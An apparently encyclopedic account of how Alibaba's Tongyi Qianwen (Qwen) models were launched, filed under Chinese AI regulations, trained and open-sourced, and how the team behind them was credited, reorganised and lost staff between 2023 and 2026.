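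The written announcement, Alibaba Cloud's *阿里云推出全新 AI 大模型支持企业数智化转型* (2023), gave more detail about the first uses. DingTalk would use the model to summarise meetings, write emails, draft business plans and turn a photograph of a sketch into a small working app. Tmall Genie, Alibaba's smart speaker, would make up stories for children and suggest recipes, trips and workout music.

Companies could also create their own versions by adding their industry's knowledge to the finished model on Alibaba Cloud's servers, instead of paying to pretrain one from scratch. The phone maker Oppo agreed to build its AI systems on Tongyi Qianwen, and companies including the carmaker Geely and the clothing brand Bosideng said they would explore uses with Alibaba Cloud.

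The general public could not use the model that day. Alibaba Cloud invited business customers in mainland China to test it, and developers there could apply for trial access through an *API*, a connection that lets one program send requests to another. Image understanding and picture generation were not yet available. The written announcement described them as coming "soon", although Zhou, according to 鍾, listed multimodal understanding among the model's abilities.

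When DAMO announced M6 in 2021, it gave the model's parameter count and claimed a world record. Alibaba Cloud gave no parameter count, test results or description of the training for Tongyi Qianwen. Much of its announcement was about discounts on computing, of up to 40 per cent on a new type of server and up to 70 per cent on storage. The announcement did not mention DAMO, but some journalists still named it, and in September SiliconANGLE (2023) described the April model as a DAMO Academy product.

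### What the rules required

China's rules for generative AI did not yet exist when Alibaba released the model, though accounts of the launch sometimes suggest it was released under them. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published a draft for comment that same week. 解 and 赵 (2023), two lawyers at the firm Han Kun, date the draft to 10 April, one day before the launch, in their analysis *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*. The final version, the Interim Measures, is dated 10 July and took effect on 15 August.

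The Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022) did apply in April, having been in force since 10 January 2023. These provisions govern "deep synthesis", the use of algorithms to generate or alter text, pictures, sound and video. Companies that offer such services, and companies that supply the technology behind them, must file their algorithms if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. On 31 July, before the Interim Measures took effect, a large app store removed nearly 100 apps connected with ChatGPT and cited the deep synthesis provisions, according to 解 and 赵.

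The Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (the Interim Measures, 2023) covers services that generate content for the public in mainland China. Companies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public are exempt. An invitation-only trial for businesses would seem to qualify, but 解 and 赵 warned that a trial with enough users might count as a public service. They gave the same warning about a model sold to a business that then used it to answer its own customers.

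The Interim Measures had two main requirements for public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people. The rules don't define this category, and the lawyers found that officials read it broadly. It could include a service that was open to anyone or that let users post comments.

The first requirement was a security assessment, which covered a company's staffing, internal rules, data protection, user account management and content checks. The regulator had not yet published detailed instructions for generative AI, and the police and the industry ministry could ask for their own assessments.

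The second was algorithm filing, which worked as follows:

1. The company registered itself in the regulator's online system and explained who was responsible for the security of its algorithms and how they did the job.
2. Once the regulator had accepted this, the company described the algorithm and submitted its own assessment of the risks.
3. It also described the product or technical service that used the algorithm.
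4. The regulator had 30 working days to decide. Requests for missing documents usually stretched this to two or three months, and successful filings then appeared in public lists, one batch at a time.

Filing was formally a registration that a company could complete up to ten working days after its service began, but in practice it worked like a permit, at least for the large chatbots. The regulator published its first list of 41 deep synthesis algorithms on 20 June. Zhang (2023), in *China Unveils First List of 41 Registered Deep Synthesis Algorithms*, reported that at least one was Alibaba's but did not say which. A second list followed on 1 September, and Digital Policy Alert's *Published Second CAC Domestic Deep Synthesis Service Algorithm Filing List* links it to permission for Chinese companies to offer chatbots to the public.

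Baidu, ByteDance and several start-ups were in the initial group of 11 companies to get permission, but Alibaba was not, according to Dao Insights' *Alibaba joins big tech firms in releasing AI chatbot to public*. Alibaba Cloud opened Tongyi Qianwen to everyone on 13 September, five months after the launch and four weeks after the Interim Measures took effect. Caixin's *Alibaba Opens AI Model to Public* (2023) reported that it did so after the authorities approved its registration. It had published a smaller version for download in August. The public could use the chatbot on its website, and companies could connect to it through Alibaba Cloud. TechNode reported that Taobao was testing a feature that answered shoppers' questions and planned to open it before the November sales.

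### An algorithm named after DAMO

Alibaba's user notice about the filings behind its Qwen products, *千问算法及模型备案信息说明*, lists the algorithm as 达摩院交互式多能型合成算法, roughly "DAMO Academy interactive multi-skilled synthesis algorithm". The notice includes an app registration from May 2025, so Alibaba was still using the academy's name at least two years after the launch.

The notice describes the algorithm in terms that would fit almost any commercial chatbot, with nothing specific to M6, OFA or any other DAMO model. A user enters text, code, a picture, sound, video or an office document. A filter checks the input, and if the input fails, the user gets a standard safe reply. Otherwise the model produces an answer, which goes through a second filter before the user sees it.

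The Guangzhou Municipal Industry and Information Technology Bureau's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引* describes three separate procedures that a service may involve: filing the algorithm, filing the large model through the company's provincial internet office, and registering any app that uses a model already on file. Alibaba's notice covers all three and names three companies. The company that registered the Tongyi app also contracts with its users under Alibaba's *通义用户服务协议* (2025). The software maker JetBrains names a fourth company, Alibaba Cloud Computing, as its supplier of Qwen-Max, another Qwen model.

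| Product | Company's role | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Tongyi Qianwen, the language model | Filed the model | Alibaba DAMO (Hangzhou) Technology |
| Tongyi Wanxiang, the image model | Filed the model | Shanghai Moda Technology |
| Tongyi app | Registered the app on 12 May 2025; signs the agreement with users | Shanghai Zhixin Puhui Technology |
| Qwen-Max | Supplies the model to JetBrains in China | Alibaba Cloud Computing |

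The notice gives a registration number for the app, Shanghai-TongYi-20250512S0081, but no number or date for the algorithm or the language model. It also does not name the company that filed the algorithm. Since Alibaba needed approval before opening the service, it probably filed the algorithm and the model before 13 September 2023.

The filing shows that a company with DAMO's name took formal responsibility to the regulator for the language model, and that Alibaba named the algorithm after the academy. This agrees with the report that three DAMO laboratories were at work in March 2023, and gives reason to doubt that everything had moved to Alibaba Cloud by the end of 2022.

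The filing doesn't show who designed or trained the model, or where those people worked when Alibaba wrote the notice. A group with many subsidiaries can choose which one files, and the choice may depend on licences or on which company had already registered with the regulator. For example, the filing for the image model, Tongyi Wanxiang, carries the name Moda, which is the Chinese name of the model-sharing website ModelScope, but this doesn't mean that the website built the model.

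## The first open weights and who has been credited for Qwen, 2023 to 2026

On 3 August 2023 Alibaba Cloud published the weights of Qwen-7B, a language model with about seven billion parameters. Developers could download it nearly six weeks before the general public could use the Tongyi Qianwen chatbot. The model's licence, the Tongyi Qianwen License Agreement, names Alibaba Cloud as the licensor. Companies may use the model commercially, but they must request a separate licence if their product has more than 100 million monthly users.

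Alibaba first said the training data contained 2.2 trillion tokens. The figure rose to 2.4 trillion for the version that *Qwen Technical Report* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2023) described in September. Alibaba did not publish the data itself. It also published a model with 14 billion parameters that September, and later added models with 1.8 and 72 billion parameters to the same public collection.

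In the 2025 LatePost interview that Pandaily translated, Zhou Jingren gave his reasons for opening the weights. He expected models to become a basic input for business, as computing and storage already were, and thought free weights would spread their use faster. He also expected outside developers to improve the technology and companies to experiment more readily with free models. He thought it was riskier to keep the weights closed, because open software tends to catch up. His examples were Android and Spark, a system for processing large amounts of data.

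By the time of the interview, developers had downloaded Qwen models 300 million times, so Zhou was explaining a decision that had already succeeded. When LatePost asked what worries Alibaba's senior managers had raised about losing paying customers, he said there had been no heated discussions. His account is hard to check because the decision was his own.

### How the team built the first Qwen models

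Qwen is a *decoder-only* transformer, which means it uses the same layers to read a text and to continue it one token at a time. PLUG and OFA had separate parts for reading and writing. Bai and colleagues adapted Qwen's design from LLaMA (now usually written Llama), a model family that Meta had released earlier in 2023. Among other changes, they gave Qwen a vocabulary of about 152,000 entries, including many common Chinese characters and words, so that a Chinese sentence takes fewer tokens.

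The published dimensions of the seven-billion model show where its parameters are. It has 32 layers and represents each token as a list of 4,096 numbers:

- Attention, the part of a layer that lets tokens draw on one another: 4 × 4,096² ≈ 67 million parameters
- The rest of the layer, which processes each token separately: 3 × 4,096 × 10,923 ≈ 134 million
- All 32 layers: ≈ 6.4 billion
- Two vocabulary tables, one for reading tokens and one for writing them: 2 × 152,000 × 4,096 ≈ 1.2 billion

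Qwen-7B has about 7.7 billion parameters in total. It has no experts to choose between, so every token passes through all 6.4 billion parameters in its layers. The trillion-parameter M6 used at most about 2.2 billion per token. Qwen-7B therefore did at least about three times as much computation per token, with less than a hundredth of the parameters.

The team also trained Qwen for much longer. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per parameter per token, which for the 14-billion model and its 3 trillion tokens gives

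6 × 14 billion × 3 trillion ≈ 2.5 × 10²³ operations

This is about 2,900 petaFLOP/s-days, nearly seven times the estimate for PLUG and four-fifths of the figure for GPT-3. The data came from web pages, encyclopedias, books and code, much of it in English and Chinese. The team removed duplicates and low-quality text and mixed in examples of instructions with their answers. OFA had also used instructions, but Bai and colleagues cite research from other laboratories for this step.

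They then turned the pretrained model into a chatbot, which the M6 and OFA papers had not attempted:

1. The team collected conversations in several styles, including examples about violence, bias and pornography, and fine-tuned the model on them.
2. Qwen models of different sizes answered the same prompts, and people scored the answers. The team used these scores to train a *reward model*, which predicts the answer that people will prefer.
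3. The chat model wrote two answers to each prompt, the reward model scored them, and training made high-scoring answers more likely.

A penalty in the third step stopped the model from changing too much in pursuit of a high score. In the usual form of this method, training raises

r(x, y) − 0.04 × log [P_new(y | x) / P_old(y | x)]

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* the answer and *r* the reward model's score. The fraction compares how likely the answer is now with how likely it was before this step. The reward model matched people's choices on only 75 per cent of the team's own test pairs, and 70 per cent when the answers came from a model that had already gone through the third step. Even so, three annotators who ranked answers to 300 Chinese instructions preferred the 14-billion-parameter model with this training to the same model without it. They still ranked it below OpenAI's GPT-4.

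On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and university subjects, the seven-billion-parameter model scored 58.2 per cent before chat training, compared with 46.8 for the Llama 2 model of the same size. The 14-billion-parameter model scored 66.3, close to the 69.8 scored by a Llama 2 model five times as large.

| | M6 (2021) | OFA (2022) | Qwen (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | One stack of layers for reading and writing, with experts in the largest versions | Encoder-decoder | Decoder-only, without experts |
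| Training data | 292 GB of Chinese text; 60.5 million pictures | About 20 million image-text pairs; 140 GB of text; 36 million other pictures | 2.2 to 3 trillion tokens of text and code |
| Kinds of data | Text and pictures | Text, pictures and locations in pictures | Text and code |
| Main purpose | A large base model for Chinese text and product images | One format for many tasks | Conversation, coding, mathematics and use of software tools |

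At roughly four bytes per token, 3 trillion tokens is about 12 terabytes of text, some forty times as much as M6-Corpus contained. For images, the team built a separate model, Qwen-VL, on top of the language model and published it in August 2023. Wang Peng, who was first author on OFA, co-wrote the Qwen-VL paper.

Some accounts call the first Qwen "based on Llama", which can mean that it follows Llama's architecture or that it was built from Llama's weights. An architecture is a plan of the calculations, and anyone can follow a published plan. Copying the weights means starting from somebody else's finished model. Some developers did this with Llama, including the Chinese-LLaMA team, which also enlarged Llama's vocabulary. *PolyLM* (Wei, Wei and colleagues, 2023) puts the original vocabulary at only 32,000 mostly English entries.

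Bai and colleagues describe using Llama's architecture, but nothing in their report suggests that they started from Meta's weights. They report pretraining their own models on trillions of tokens, and one of the three had 1.8 billion parameters, fewer than the smallest Llama's seven billion.

### Which DAMO authors reappear

The Qwen report lists 48 authors in alphabetical order. Their printed affiliation is "Qwen Team, Alibaba Group", with no mention of DAMO Academy, Alibaba Cloud or Tongyi Lab. Many had signed earlier papers as DAMO researchers. One of those papers, *OFASys* (Bai, Men and colleagues, 2022), dates from the last weeks of 2022 and presents software for training a single model on many tasks and kinds of data, such as text, sound, video and human movement. Everyone who signed it also signed the Qwen report.

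| Earlier paper | Date | Authors | Names also on the Qwen report |
|---|---|---|---|
| M6, preprint | March 2021 | 25 | 10 |
| OFA | February 2022 | 10 | 8 |
| OFASys | December 2022 | 18 | 18 |
| PolyLM | July 2023 | 18 | 6 |

Of the 48 names, 11 also appear on the M6 or OFA papers, including Lin Junyang, Yang An, Men Rui, Zhou Chang and Zhou Jingren. Adding OFASys brings the total to 20. Yet Bai and colleagues cite neither M6 nor OFA, and they cite OFASys only once, in a list of systems that can act as general-purpose agents.

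The most prominent name missing is Yang Hongxia, one of two corresponding authors on M6. OFASys and Chinese-CLIP do not list Yang either, so Yang had stopped appearing on at least some of the group's papers by November 2022. M6's three Tsinghua authors and the six Whale engineers are also missing.

PolyLM points to a second source of Qwen's staff. Wei and colleagues trained this 13-billion-parameter model for 18 languages on 640 billion tokens, and published it under DAMO's name two months before the Qwen report. Six people are listed as authors on both papers: Huang Fei, Hui Binyuan, Yu Bowen, Liu Dayiheng, Ren Xingzhang and Li Mei. The PolyLM paper does not name a laboratory within DAMO, but Huang headed the Language Technology Lab in March 2023, and the lab worked in this field.

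The Qwen report's bibliography also lists a paper on training models from human preferences that Yuan Zheng, Yuan Hongyi, Tan Chuanqi and Wang Wei wrote with Huang earlier in 2023. By August, the first three were publishing with Lin, Zhou Chang and Zhou Jingren. All of them are credited in the Qwen report. The language researchers and the M6 group were therefore working together by that summer, whatever their departments were called.

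These matches rest mostly on names, and names such as Wang Wei and Huang Fei are common in China. The report gives one email address, ericzhou.zc, which the OFA paper lists as Zhou Chang's. For OFASys, coincidence is hardly possible, since 18 names recur together after nine months. A single match is weaker evidence. Author lists also don't show how much each person did, who was in charge, or which department paid them, and an alphabetical list gives no hint of who contributed most.

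### Lin Junyang, Zhou Chang and Zhou Jingren

News reports usually credit Qwen to Lin Junyang. In March 2026 TechNode called Lin the technical lead of the Qwen team, and Caixin Global described Lin as a technical lead behind the models' rise to worldwide popularity. Lin's role as a technical lead is well supported for the later years. The claim that Lin headed the project from 2022 has weaker support, because it comes from error-prone AI-generated digests attached to the Caixin Global article and another Caixin report.

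The same digests call Zhou Chang the former technical head of Alibaba's large models, and papers from the time support this. OFA, OFASys and the Qwen report all list Zhou Chang as the contact, a role that usually goes to a senior author who answers for the whole work. Zhou Chang also ran the Intelligent Computing Lab in practice in March 2023. Zhou Chang was therefore probably the senior technical figure when the first Qwen models appeared. Lin may have led Qwen within that larger group, or taken over when Zhou Chang left.

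LatePost called Zhou Jingren the main decision-maker behind publishing the weights, and Caixin Global's digest reports that insiders credited him, rather than Lin, with the open-source strategy. LatePost was introducing its own interview with Zhou, so it had more reason to flatter him than the insiders did. Both reports are compatible with Lin's reputation, since Zhou could have decided to publish models that Lin had built.

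### Departures and the end of the Tongyi name

In 2024 Zhou Chang moved to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, to lead work on images and other visual data for its Doubao models. According to the digest of Caixin's *Alibaba's AI Model Chief Resigns* (2026), Alibaba began arbitration against him over a non-compete agreement. LatePost's interview with Zhou Jingren gives this account some support. When the reporter told him that ByteDance and others had hired key Alibaba staff at high salaries, he replied that such moves were normal. LatePost had also learned that Tongyi promoted all its researchers by one grade in 2024 and raised their pay.

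In the second half of that year, Alibaba moved its consumer AI products from Alibaba Cloud to another business group, under Wu Jia. Zhou Jingren said this let his researchers concentrate on the technology. By early March 2026, Alibaba had reunited the models and the consumer apps in name, under the single brand Qwen.

Lin submitted a resignation on 3 March 2026, the day after the team released its small Qwen3.5 models, and announced it on X on 4 March: "me stepping down. bye my beloved qwen." Yu Bowen, who led *post-training* (the work that turns a pretrained model into a useful assistant), also resigned on 4 March. Hui Binyuan, who led the coding models, had left for Meta in January. Yu and Hui had both worked on PolyLM.

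Lin gave no reason in the post. According to the Caixin digests, Lin wanted one team to handle both pretraining and post-training, which others in the industry were separating, and wanted Qwen to have more control over its computing systems. Alibaba Cloud, meanwhile, was putting more weight on industry-specific products. One digest reports a plan to "spin off" Qwen, but TechNode describes a reorganisation of the model teams inside Tongyi Lab, which would not require a separate company. The reorganisation is well supported, but the accounts of Lin's motives are second-hand.

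Alibaba replied within days that it would keep investing in large models and publishing them, and it has done so. In August 2026 it released the weights of a Qwen3.8 model with 2.4 trillion parameters, although companies that earn more than US$50 million a year from providing models need a commercial licence. Lin later founded a start-up, Pragmatik Labs.

### From Alibaba Cloud to Token Foundry

Alibaba reorganised its AI work three times between March and June 2026, according to DoNews's opinion column *周靖人走下主舞台* (2026). In March it created Alibaba Token Hub, a business group under Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu. In April it turned Tongyi Lab into a full business unit for large models and made Zhou Jingren chief AI architect of a new technology committee. In June it merged the large-model unit with another laboratory to form Token Foundry. 字母榜's *Qwen新1号位首次亮相，刘大一恒能否顶住压力？* (2026) identifies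 the other laboratory as the Future Life Lab and reports that Wu took direct charge of the merged unit.

| Period in 2026 | Unit developing Qwen | Head of the unit | Leader of Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until early March | Tongyi Lab | Zhou Jingren | Lin Junyang |
| March to June | Tongyi Lab, then the large-model business unit | Zhou Jingren | Zhou Jingren, temporarily |
| June to September | Token Foundry | Eddie Wu | No permanent leader |
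| From September | Token Foundry | Eddie Wu | Liu Dayiheng |

Zhou Jingren became Alibaba's first chief scientist in June and was tasked with setting up a new institute for long-term AI research. DoNews interprets this as a loss of power despite the grander title. He did lose control of the unit that develops Qwen. He was also absent from the main stage of the Apsara Conference in September, where he had presented the new models alone for 50 minutes a year earlier. But he spoke as chief scientist at another conference that month, and Alibaba denied that he was leaving.

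Li Feifei, a database specialist, succeeded him as chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud. The Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li, whose name is the same with the surname first, is a different person. Her team used Qwen to train a low-cost reasoning model, according to Pandaily.

Liu Dayiheng's appointment became known on 21 September 2026. The Information's *Alibaba Appoints New Head of Qwen LLM Team* confirmed it with two employees. Liu had been a corresponding author of PolyLM, and after Lin's departure ran pretraining while temporarily overseeing post-training and coding, according to DoNews's *消息称刘大一恒将出任阿里千问大模型新负责人* (2026). *站上云栖大会主论坛的年轻人* (2026), in the Hangzhou newspaper 都市快报, reports that Liu joined DAMO Academy in 2021 after winning a place on Huawei's programme for exceptional graduates. The two articles name different universities for Liu's doctorate.

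Liu's full title places Qwen in Token Foundry, within Alibaba Token Hub, and does not mention Alibaba Cloud. Qwen's developers therefore no longer belong to Alibaba Cloud, though many descriptions still name it as the developer. They remain closely connected to the cloud company, which sells access to the models and which Wu has headed, along with the group, since 2023. At the September conference, Wu said that future models would grow to between five and ten trillion parameters. DAMO had already reached ten trillion with M6-10T in 2021.

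Reports of departures continued. Zhou Hao, formerly of Google DeepMind, had taken over post-training from Yu Bowen. On 27 November 2026 the Qwen team denied an online report that Zhou had left and said it would sue the publisher, according to TechNode's *Alibaba denies Qwen post-training chief’s departure, plans lawsuit over rumor* (2026).
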